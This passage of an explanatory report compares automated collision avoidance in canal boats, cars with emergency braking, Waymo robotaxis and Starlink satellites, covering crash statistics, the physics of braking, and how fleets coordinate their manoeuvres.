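|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others hold course and speed | 60 | 13 | 5 | 112 |
| Others react, and their goals are estimated | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Others react, and the boats share their goals | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One computer plans for all four boats | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

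Planning with straight-line forecasts failed in 18 of 60 runs. It did worst in a narrow canal, the Herengracht, where only 9 of 20 runs succeeded. Each boat assumed the other three would go straight, but they were turning. Even when just two boats met head-on, planning this way failed in 8 of 100 runs, and in a quarter of the runs both boats turned left when the rule was to turn right.

This is a much larger effect than interaction-aware prediction had in the driving tests, where it mainly helped cars make progress. One reason may be that all four boats ran the same planner with the same priorities, so each was predicting software just like its own. A fishing crew or a ferry captain would be less likely to act as predicted. In earlier work by the same group, the planner stopped its boat when a human-steered vessel ignored the rules, and continued once that vessel had passed. That is reasonable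 for a small boat on a canal, but a large ship can't stop quickly.

On the Herengracht, the boats took 56 seconds on average when they had to estimate each other's goals and about 41 seconds when they shared them. The estimates extended each boat's course in a straight line, which was often wrong while four boats were avoiding one another.

Trevisan and colleagues then tested two 90 cm model boats on a lake. The boats completed ten head-on and ten crossing encounters at no more than 0.3 metres per second, without a collision or a rule violation. They sent each other their positions and speeds by Wi-Fi, so the trial didn't test whether they could detect each other. Twenty successes in a row are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. The trial didn't include a third boat. Planning for two boats took 81 milliseconds on a current laptop processor, within the 100 milliseconds available,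 but planning for five took 212 milliseconds.

Lercher and colleagues tested larger vessels, 175 m or more long, but only in simulation. Their seven encounters involved two to four vessels. Before each encounter, the vessels exchanged proposed combinations of paths until they found the ones acceptable to all, then picked one of these using a public formula. No vessels collided, but they broke 13 duties in total. In each case, the vessel could have kept the duty only by doing worse on another of equal or higher rank. In the triangle encounter, all three vessels turned right, so each failed to hold its course for one of the others.

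The vessels in that study reacted to one another only while they were planning. Once an encounter began, each had to follow its chosen path to the end, so the simulation couldn't show what happens when a vessel changes its plan partway through. The method also needs every ship to take part in the exchange. The researchers ran four further tests in which one vessel ignored the rules and the others responded lawfully. A check based on public information identified the vessel ignoring the rules in three tests. In the fourth, that vessel was the stand-on vessel and had done nothing unlawful.

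### Where uncrewed ships sail now

Large cargo ships that cross oceans without a crew are still a longer-term prospect, according to Reiner (2026) in *Autonomy Offshore*. Smaller uncrewed vessels already survey the seabed, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor offshore wind farms.

Most of this work still involves people. *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026) describes coastal surveillance in the Middle East by Ocean Infinity, where Haagensen is an executive. Operators in one control centre on shore watch several uncrewed vessels at the same time and intervene when necessary. How well this works depends partly on how many vessels an operator can follow at once.

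The shipping industry is considering leaving the bridge of large ships unmanned, but only for part of the voyage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports on a concept study for a very large ore carrier in which software would navigate alone only in low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean. The International Maritime Organization adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026, but it isn't mandatory yet (Kei, *MASS Momentum*, 2026).

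An ore carrier in mid-ocean seldom has ships on both sides at once. Small uncrewed vessels often work near the coast, where they are more likely to meet fishing boats, ferries and crews with their own local customs. If an uncrewed vessel misjudges what another vessel will do, the operator who has to notice the mistake may be many miles away.

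## What does sudden braking or swerving do to the cars around it?

When a car brakes hard automatically, it can avoid a collision at the front but cause one at the back. The driver behind has only a second or two to work out what the car is doing, compared with the several minutes a ship's officers usually have to interpret another vessel's movements, and often can't see what the car is braking for. This driver is the third party in most of what follows.

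### How hard should a car brake?

Suppose a car with an autonomous collision-avoidance system is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when an obstacle appears in its lane. Another car is following 25 m behind at the same speed. Its driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the first car does, and slows at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²).

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in v² / 2a. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the own car brakes at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road, the own car stops in 900 / 16, or about 56 m. The follower travels 45 m before reacting and needs another 75 m to stop, for a total of 120 m. Since it started 25 m behind, it can stop in time only if the own car travels at least 95 m before stopping. The follower therefore hits the own car 2.7 seconds after the own car starts braking, while going 14 m/s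 (52 km/h) faster.

If the own car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks to 20.5 m before the follower reacts. The follower then brakes harder than the own car and matches its speed after 4.5 seconds, when the gap is 11.5 m. But the own car needs 112.5 m of clear road ahead to stop.

| Own car's braking | Clear road needed | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | The follower hits the own car after 2.7 seconds |
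| 4.7 m/s² | 95 m | The follower stops just short |
| 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | The gap never falls below 11.5 m |

If the obstacle is more than 95 m away, the braking car can avoid both hitting it and being hit from behind by braking gently enough. If the obstacle is between 56 and 95 m away, the braking car can stop in time, but the car behind will hit it however the braking is spread out.

Even then, the strength of the braking matters. If the obstacle is 70 m away, braking at 6.4 m/s² is just enough to stop the car in time, and the follower hits it at a relative speed of 10 m/s. A system that always brakes as hard as possible would raise that speed to 14 m/s without any benefit in front. A system that senses only the road ahead can't choose between the two, because it can't detect whether there is a car behind.

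Gentler braking is also risky, because the system may have misjudged the distance or the obstacle may move closer. If the obstacle is a pedestrian, it makes sense to brake hard even with a car close behind, because the people in both cars are far better protected than the pedestrian.

### What has automatic emergency braking done to crash rates?

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when the system predicts a collision with something ahead. In many cars, a warning sounds first. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police-reported crashes in 22 American states from 2010 to 2014 to measure the effect on how often cars hit the vehicle ahead and how often they were hit from behind.

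| System | Rate of hitting the vehicle in front | Rate of being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −13% |
| Automatic braking up to 19 mph, without a warning | −43% | −12% |
| Warning, plus automatic braking at higher speeds too | −50% | +20% |

For the first and last systems, Cicchino compared cars of the same model with and without the optional equipment. The low-speed system was standard on two Volvo models, so Cicchino compared those with other manufacturers' luxury cars, which is a less exact comparison.

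Speed may explain much of the difference between the last two rows. With the same reaction time and braking as in the example, a follower needs to be 14 m behind to avoid a car that brakes fully from 19 mph (30 km/h), but 64 m behind if the car brakes from 67 mph (108 km/h). Few drivers leave that much room. A warning alone may help the driver behind because the warned driver starts to slow earlier and more gently. These are only possible explanations, and people who pay extra for a safety system may also drive in different traffic from those who don't.

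For example, a group of cars without the system might hit the car in front 100 times and be hit from behind 100 times. With the warning and automatic braking, those figures would become 50 and 120. The total would fall from 200 to 170, a 15% reduction, which is much smaller than the 50% reduction in hitting the car in front. If every car had the system, the following car would also be half as likely to hit the one ahead, so there would be 40% fewer crashes overall (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6).

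People in other vehicles benefit too. Cicchino found that with the combined system, crashes in which the equipped car hit the one in front and injured someone in another vehicle fell by 59%. On these figures, the system does much more good than harm, but it shifts some of the remaining risk to being hit from behind.

Later research confirms that automatic braking helps cars avoid hitting the vehicle in front. A joint study by the American road safety regulator and several carmakers found 46% fewer rear-end crashes for cars with automatic braking built between 2015 and 2017, and 52% fewer for those built between 2021 and 2023, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*.

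The later studies cover the side effect much less, partly because of how researchers count crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published early results in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*. These results exclude crashes in which another vehicle hit the equipped car from behind and the equipped car hit nothing in front. Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, sorted more than 160,000 crashes by whether the vehicle in front was a car, a truck or a motorcycle.

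*Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) studied pickup trucks using two methods, one of which compared how often pickups hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. This method uses hits from behind to measure how much traffic each pickup meets, which assumes that the warning and braking system doesn't affect them. If the system increases hits from behind, the method exaggerates the benefit. With Cicchino's figures of a 50% reduction in front hits and a 20% increase in hits from behind, the ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5 / 1.2, or 0.42, and the reduction would appear as 58%.

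Cicchino's 20% therefore remains an important estimate, although it comes from cars more than a decade old. The figure could be lower today because many more of the cars behind now have automatic braking, and newer systems may brake more smoothly.

### What if there is nothing to brake for?

When a system brakes by mistake, it creates a risk of a rear-end collision without preventing a collision ahead. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated mistaken braking in cars from several manufacturers.

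The largest recent case to close involved 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA had 300 reports of unexpected slowing when it opened the investigation in 2022. Tesla changed its software early that year, and the number of reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

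NHTSA moved two investigations into Honda to the last stage before it can seek a recall. The first covered nearly 3 million cars and had drawn 1,294 complaints by the time it reached that stage in April 2024, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes the second, which covered about 295,000 Insights and Passports and reached that stage in January 2025.

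Honda knew of 412 reports that might relate to the second case, or about one for every 700 cars. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* includes Honda's reply that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Even if that is true, the driver behind is just as surprised when the system is working as designed as when it is faulty.

Complaints give only a rough idea of how often false braking happens, since most drivers probably never report it. Even if only one event in a hundred led to a complaint, the first Honda case would represent about 130,000 events over several years, and not all of them would end in a collision. Cicchino estimated that equipping every American car with a warning and automatic braking could have prevented almost a million police-reported crashes in 2014. On this evidence, false braking justifies improving these systems but not removing them.

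The balance could change at higher speeds. A new American standard will require automatic braking to work at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), and at that speed the follower in the example would need to be 94 m behind. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to delay the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

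### Why is automatic steering harder?

At high speed, a car needs less road to steer round an obstacle than to stop. Suppose it can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², and must move 3 m to the side. It accelerates sideways for the first half of that distance and slows its sideways motion for the second half. The whole move takes 2 × √(3 / 6), or about 1.4 seconds.

| Speed | Road needed to stop | Road needed to swerve |
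|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 14 m | 21 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56 m | 42 m |

Above about 80 km/h, a car can avoid some obstacles only by steering, although the figures leave out the time it needs to begin turning. But swerving takes the car into space that someone else may be using or about to use, whereas braking keeps it in its own lane, where the driver behind already has a duty to leave room. In the lorry example, the driver behind swerved into the same gap. The system has to check the next lane for traffic in front, alongside and behind before it starts to steer.

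An automatic steering system also shares the steering wheel with the driver. Bundeswehr University Munich explains that if the wheel turns with the system, the force must be low enough for the driver to override a manoeuvre started in error. If the system steers the tyres without turning the wheel, the wheel and tyres may point in different directions when the driver takes back control.

People find evasive steering hard too, mainly when they can't tell where the other vehicle is going. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) tested 64 British drivers in a simulator. After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving at 40 mph, an oncoming car left its lane, on course to hit them 5.15 seconds later. Each driver faced only one such emergency, so nobody could learn to expect it.

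| What the oncoming car did | Drivers who avoided it |
|---|---|
| Crossed the driver's lane towards the near edge of the road | 19 of 21 |
| Stayed close to the centre line | 20 of 21 |
| Drove straight down the middle of the driver's lane | 3 of 22 |

All three emergencies gave participants the same amount of time and a way past. In the first two, participants could see which side would be free. In the third, the oncoming driver might have carried on across the road or returned to the correct lane. Many participants first steered towards the edge of the road and then changed their minds.

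The three drivers who escaped all steered towards the centre of the road without braking, and two of them ran off the road afterwards. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, they would probably have hit it, while several of those who crashed would have got past. Johnson and colleagues therefore warn against hindsight bias, judging a manoeuvre by a result nobody could have known in advance.

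They also calculated all the places the driver's car could reach in the next four seconds, and removed those the oncoming car could also reach. The remaining places were guaranteed to be safe under their assumptions about how sharply each car could manoeuvre. In the first two emergencies, a safe area eventually appeared. In the third, none appeared once the oncoming car had crossed into the lane, so a system that steered only into guaranteed safe areas would not have steered at all.

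A computer would react faster than these drivers, who typically took 3.5 to 4 seconds to start braking or steering, but it would then have to choose a side when the other car's path was least certain. The study was also limited by its fairly basic simulator, and drivers in no real danger may behave differently. The researchers counted only collisions with the oncoming car, although in the first emergency the drivers escaped by steering towards the oncoming lane, where on a real road they might have met the next car.

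### Could cars agree on a manoeuvre?

Radio messages between cars could remove some of this uncertainty, as they do between airliners. *MuCCA* (Multi-Car Collision Avoidance), a British government announcement, describes a demonstration at a test track in Leicestershire. Two cars approached a stationary one, exchanged messages 50 times a second and steered round it together without human help. One car can move over to give the other room to avoid an obstacle.

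In the braking example, a message could also remove most of the follower's reaction time. If the follower began to brake 0.1 seconds after the car ahead, instead of 1.5 seconds, it would stop about 3 m behind that car, even if the car ahead braked at 8 m/s².

This works only if the following vehicle has the same equipment, and for many years most won't. The project therefore included software from Cranfield University that predicts how human drivers are likely to react, which is difficult in an emergency. One successful demonstration with a single stationary obstacle on a closed track also provides little evidence of how often the method would fail in traffic. The developers planned to test harder situations and higher speeds next, mainly in simulation.

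### How often do other drivers hit self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars brake and steer by themselves all the time, so their crash records give some evidence of how other drivers cope with them. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures for crashes in which anyone was hurt include these types:

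| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected with human drivers.

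In most of them, somebody else seems to have hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed the company's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
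| Moving | 13 |
| Giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopping for a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Understanding AI concludes that human mistakes caused the great majority of the 78 crashes. A car that is hit while waiting at a red light is hard to blame. But the following driver can be legally responsible for a crash that smoother braking by the car ahead would have prevented, as in the example with the follower 25 m behind. In at least two cases, the Waymo may have stopped unnecessarily. One stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights. In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and moved into the right lane because a dog had run into the road, and another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

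Comparing rates avoids the argument about blame, since people also hit human-driven cars at traffic lights. Waymo's figures don't separate the two roles in a front-to-rear crash, but they allow a rough estimate. Each two-car crash of this kind has one car that hits and one that is hit, so in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85, the car would be the one hit from behind. If nearly all of Waymo's 88 crashes were hits from behind, as the review of 78 crashes suggests, other drivers hit its cars from behind about as often as they hit anyone else's. Nearly all of the improvement would then come from Waymo's cars not running into the vehicle in front.

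That would ease the fear that cautious robotaxis attract rear-end crashes. It would also mean Waymo has done little to reduce the type of crash that depends most on how other drivers react.

An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall result. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles up to 2024, counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

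Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different objection in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out motorways, where sudden braking is most dangerous for the car behind.

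### When a car stops in a live lane

A self-driving car that can't continue will often stop where it is. This keeps the people inside from driving into something, but the stopped car is an obstacle that puts others at risk for as long as it stays there.

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for motorways onto US Route 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 m past the entrance ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came down the ramp and drove round it. The fifth, a Honda, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

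Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out this collision because nothing hit the Waymo car. The comparison includes a crash only if there was contact with Waymo's car, because police records of human crashes leave out vehicles that nothing hit. This rule makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes collisions in which the automated car endangered only other people. The same gap exists in the aviation simulations that ignored near collisions between the other two aircraft.

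Understanding AI describes other stops of this kind. A passenger said that in March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area, braked hard and blocked a motorway ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved round it. In Wuhan the next month, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over the city at once, some on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault shared by a whole fleet can therefore create many obstacles at the same time.

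However, moving after a collision can be worse than staying still. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A rule to stay still after a collision would have prevented the dragging. But in Arizona in November 2025, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had got out while it was moving, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The right response depends on details that the car may not detect, which is one reason companies keep remote staff.

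Waymo's latest motorway incidents involved cars that kept going. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction. In a separate incident, another tried to get round police cars that were slowing the traffic. According to Sataua, there were no collisions or injuries, but on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended driverless motorway trips in all its cities, for the second time in 2026. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and it still tests on motorways outside California with a specialist at the wheel.

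## Can satellites dodge automatically without surprising one another?

Satellite operators have much more time than drivers to avoid a collision, but they mostly can't watch the traffic around them. They rely on forecasts, which become wrong as soon as another satellite changes its orbit without notice. Automatic dodging works best against debris and dead satellites, which can't manoeuvre, and is harder when the other satellite can dodge too.

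### From a warning to a burn

An operator first sends a screening centre an ephemeris, a file of the satellite's predicted positions, including any planned manoeuvres. The centre compares this path with those of the other objects it tracks and reports each conjunction, or predicted close approach. For American operators, the centre is usually the 19th Space Defense Squadron, part of the US Space Force.

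Software then estimates the probability of a collision. If the objects are small compared with the uncertainty in their paths, and the uncertainty is the same in every direction, the probability is roughly

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the predicted miss distance, R is the combined radius of the two objects and σ is the typical error in the forecast. The following examples use a combined radius of 10 m and invented errors:

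| Predicted miss | Typical error | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | No | Yes |
| 500 m | 100 m | 1 in 54 million | No | No |
| 60 m | 200 m | 1 in 840 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are the thresholds that most operators and SpaceX use. In the first two rows, the satellites pass at the same distance, but better tracking makes a dodge unnecessary. In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, Oktenli (2026) stresses that the probability is an estimate that depends on the model and tracking data. Air drag, which changes with space weather, is a large source of error. In *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says that satellites are often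 "dodging ghosts".

If the probability exceeds the threshold, the operator or the satellite's software plans a short thruster burn. In a low orbit, speeding up by 0.1 metres per second raises the satellite's path by about 350 m half an orbit later, some 45 minutes after the burn. The last step is to check the new path for new conjunctions, because a satellite could avoid one object and move towards another.

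*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes how SpaceX's Starlink satellites avoid collisions using software on board. SpaceX asks for reports on every object within a large volume around each satellite's path, so the satellite has data on its neighbours even if it moves some distance. Each satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours about every ten minutes. Its routine planning software can change manoeuvres scheduled more than 12 hours ahead. Within 12 hours, only the collision-avoidance software can change the plan, and it keeps adjusting the path until the risk is acceptable.

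Despite this check, a manoeuvre sometimes causes a new conjunction more than 12 hours later, and the satellite then has to manoeuvre again. Hejduk and colleagues say SpaceX accepts this. SpaceX's published totals don't separate these follow-on manoeuvres from the rest, so they don't show how often one manoeuvre leads to another.

### How one burn spoils everyone else's forecast

A satellite that speeds up rises into a slightly higher orbit, which takes longer to complete, so it falls behind its predicted position. The gap along the orbit after a time t is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by t. After a burn that adds 0.1 metres per second, the satellite is 1.6 km behind its predicted position after one 90-minute orbit, 8.6 km after eight hours and 26 km after a day.

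Once a satellite dodges, every forecast that used its old path is wrong. Some operators may manoeuvre to avoid it when it is no longer coming near their satellites, and others may have no warning that it now is. An operator who has just planned a dodge may have chosen a path that the satellite now occupies.

Sharing the plan prevents this only if the screening centre can process it in time. In 2024 the centre ran its screening every eight hours, Newman and Hejduk (2024) report in *Automating Maneuvers*. They advised operators that automate manoeuvres to share their plans 16 hours ahead, in case a plan missed one screening and had to wait for the next.

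In July 2026 the screening interval was still eight hours. The Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026) says that a new civil system of that name (TraCSS) screens every four hours. By the same reasoning, that would cut the notice to eight hours. Operators can also submit a possible manoeuvre at any time and get results within minutes. But Jewett's *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* (2026) reports that TraCSS was still a pilot project in August 2026 because of uncertainty over its budget. More than 70 owners and operators had joined by then.

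Hejduk and colleagues report that a Starlink satellite in its working orbit usually manoeuvres within about five hours of finalising the plan, so it can move before another operator receives a result from the eight-hour screening that includes the new path. SpaceX publishes updated Starlink paths every hour, which removes most of this delay, but only for operators who collect and screen them.

### A miss of 9,000 metres becomes 60

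SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which another operator's satellite manoeuvred unexpectedly. It was due to pass a Starlink satellite at a distance of about 9,000 m, far enough for the probability of a collision to be zero. It was already manoeuvring, but its operator didn't share an ephemeris. Five hours before closest approach, it manoeuvred again, and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 m.

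A burn of only 0.17 metres per second, entirely along the orbit, could have done this. With the 200 m error used in the table, the probability of a collision would have risen from practically zero to about 1 in 840.

SpaceX detected the manoeuvre with Stargaze, a tracking system that uses the star trackers on Starlink satellites. These small cameras, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, also pick up passing objects. The fleet's nearly 30,000 star trackers make about 30 million detections a day. Stargaze published the other satellite's new path and sent out new warnings, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a dodge that brought the risk back to zero. SpaceX argues that slower tracking, slower screening or a need for human approval might have made this impossible.

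This is one company's account of its own product, and it doesn't name the other satellite. But the basic problem is easy to check. With screening every eight hours, a manoeuvre five hours before a conjunction could go unnoticed until afterwards.

### Aeolus and the missed page

In September 2019, people settled a similar encounter by email. Aeolus, a European Space Agency satellite that measured winds, was on course to come close to Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's first 60 Starlink satellites. ESA (2019) gives the timeline:

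| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| About a week before | American tracking data showed a possible conjunction at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September |
| Wednesday | ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act |
| Thursday evening | The probability of a collision passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
| Sunday | The probability reached about 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent Aeolus the commands to manoeuvre |
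| Monday, 10:14 to 10:18 | Aeolus fired its thrusters three times to pass about 350 m higher |

SpaceX didn't respond to the later, higher estimates. According to SpaceNews, the company blamed a fault in its paging system. It was also a holiday weekend in the United States. Starlink 44's automatic avoidance system wasn't active because SpaceX was bringing the satellite down as a test.

Aeolus still passed safely. ESA credits the early contact, which let it plan a manoeuvre knowing that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. To avoid a single collision, a firm promise not to move is as useful as an offer to move. But the promise depended on continued communication between the operators. If SpaceX's staff had received the new estimate and moved Starlink 44 without telling ESA, both satellites could have manoeuvred at once.

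In the 2019 Aeolus encounter, the people involved had several days, and one side had agreed not to manoeuvre. Those involved in the 2025 case had five hours and no agreement. ESA concluded from the 2019 encounter that relying on email would not work with many more satellites in orbit, and called for automated coordination.

### One manoeuvre every 76 seconds

Starlink now has more than 10,000 satellites. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 collision-avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or one about every 76 seconds:

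| Satellites | Manoeuvres in six months | Average per satellite per year |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 65,137 | 36 |
| Second generation | 142,015 | 46 |

Starlink performed 144,404 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, down from 148,696 in the previous six months, according to de Selding in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

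More manoeuvres don't necessarily mean that orbits have become more dangerous. SpaceX has added satellites, and it has also lowered its threshold, which de Selding notes makes such increases hard to interpret. The satellites now manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, or when the predicted miss distance is too small. The usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 is more than 300 times higher. (The earlier figures of 1 in 100,000 and 12 manoeuvres per satellite per year are therefore out of date.)

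A few satellites cause a disproportionate share of avoidance manoeuvres. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times, about ten times a day, to avoid a single Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji. The ten satellites at the top of SpaceX's list caused 13,541 manoeuvres, or 6.5% of the total.

### Who moves, and when

Other operators hardly ever moved for Starlink. Outside special agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 such manoeuvres in the six months.

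The difference in thresholds probably explains much of this. If the probability of a collision is 1 in 100,000, a Starlink satellite will move, but a satellite whose operator uses the usual threshold won't. Once the Starlink satellite has moved, the risk is lower still and the other operator has no reason to act. The company with the strictest threshold therefore does almost all the dodging without anyone having to negotiate.

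Hejduk and colleagues explain that, under a formal arrangement with NASA, SpaceX always moves its own satellite when one from each fleet might collide. NASA shares its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and doesn't change them afterwards. This works, but it means NASA can't move its satellites at short notice.

A different arrangement, which SpaceX calls "time-domain deconfliction", applies when another operator's satellites climb or descend through Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision at first, and SpaceX takes over closer to the conjunction. If the changeover came 12 hours before the conjunction, for example, the other operator could dodge at any time until then. If the satellite's thrusters failed or the manoeuvre removed only part of the risk, SpaceX would still have 12 hours to act.

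This gives two chances to prevent a collision, and the two operators don't manoeuvre at the same time. They also don't need to contact each other about every conjunction. As a side effect, SpaceX can't always tell whether the other satellite moved to avoid Starlink or for another reason, so it's uncertain how often others dodge Starlink satellites.

SpaceX can apply one rule to both satellites when both are its own. Li, Li and colleagues, in *A Networking Perspective on Starlink's Self-Driving LEO Mega-Constellation*, studied Starlink's conjunctions from April to August 2022 and found that both satellites belonged to Starlink in 52% of them. The satellite with more space around it made the manoeuvre in 98% of cases. Unlike the airliners' tie-break by transponder address, this rule takes nearby traffic into account. It requires knowing where all the neighbours are, which is much easier within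 one company.

### Why two automatic fleets need a shared hub

Letting SpaceX do the dodging works as long as the other satellite keeps to its published path, but not when a second fleet also plans its own manoeuvres at short notice. Hejduk and colleagues consider that case impossible to resolve under the existing system, because neither fleet can tell the other its plans quickly enough.

If two satellites are due to pass 50 m apart and both raise their paths by 350 m, they will still pass about 50 m apart. Even if the operators agree that only one fleet will dodge, the other fleet's satellites still make small routine burns to hold their positions, often daily, and one of these could cancel out the dodge.

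NASA faced the problem when it found a launch for Starling, a group of four small satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. The rocket was originally due to release them at 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink network. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but Starling still had conjunctions with Starlink satellites. NASA and SpaceX took the opportunity to design a shared hub.

The hub keeps the latest planned path of every satellite taking part. When an operator submits a new path, the hub checks it against all the others and returns the results in less than a minute. In the 2023 design, an operator can submit a path in one of three ways:

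| Type of path | What the hub does |
|---|---|
| Trial | Checks it and tells only the operator who sent it |
| Conditional | Adopts it as the satellite's path if it causes no serious conjunction |
| Definitive | Adopts it in any case and warns everybody affected |

The designers at first wanted everyone to use conditional paths, so that the hub would hold only safe paths. They found this would be unfair, because whichever operator sent the next update would have to move, even if a change in air drag had caused the conjunction. Operators who updated their forecasts more often would have to dodge more, which would reward those who shared less.

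They also rejected a central authority that would decide who must move. Operators would have to give it private details about their satellites, and it couldn't force a foreign operator to obey.

Instead, the hub lists each serious conjunction on a shared board, where the operators mark whether they will move. "None" means neither has decided. "Claimed" means one operator will move and will soon submit a new, safe path, while the other should avoid changing course. "Refused" means one operator won't move, perhaps because its satellite has no thrusters, it is too late to plan a burn, or the risk is below its own threshold. The other operator then knows that it must act.

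This does for satellites roughly what the "do not climb" message does for airliners, except that a claim is voluntary, while an airborne system must obey the message. An operator could also exploit the rules by waiting. If one operator must commit to a manoeuvre 24 hours ahead and the other can wait until 12 hours ahead, the second can leave all the dodging to the first. Hejduk and colleagues suggest that licensing authorities check the hub's records afterwards to deal with this.

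### What the Starling test showed

SpaceX built and ran the screening service that came out of this work. NASA reports that Starling used the service to accept responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself.

The test showed that the messages and the software worked together in orbit. It is weak evidence about safety, because NASA describes the encounter as a "conjunction simulation test". The plan was to practise on conjunctions well below the usual threshold, while people watched and could switch the automatic system off, and to have people handle any serious conjunction. Only one of the two satellites moved, so the test didn't show what happens when both fleets plan to move, or when one claims a conjunction and then fails to act.

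Other operators can now use SpaceX's service for free, and it typically returns results in less than a minute, according to Starlink's documentation. The service offers two of the three types of path in the original design, definitive and trial (which Starlink calls "hypothetical"). Before making a manoeuvre, a fleet that dodges automatically can therefore test it against any current plans that other operators have shared.

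### Operators who don't share

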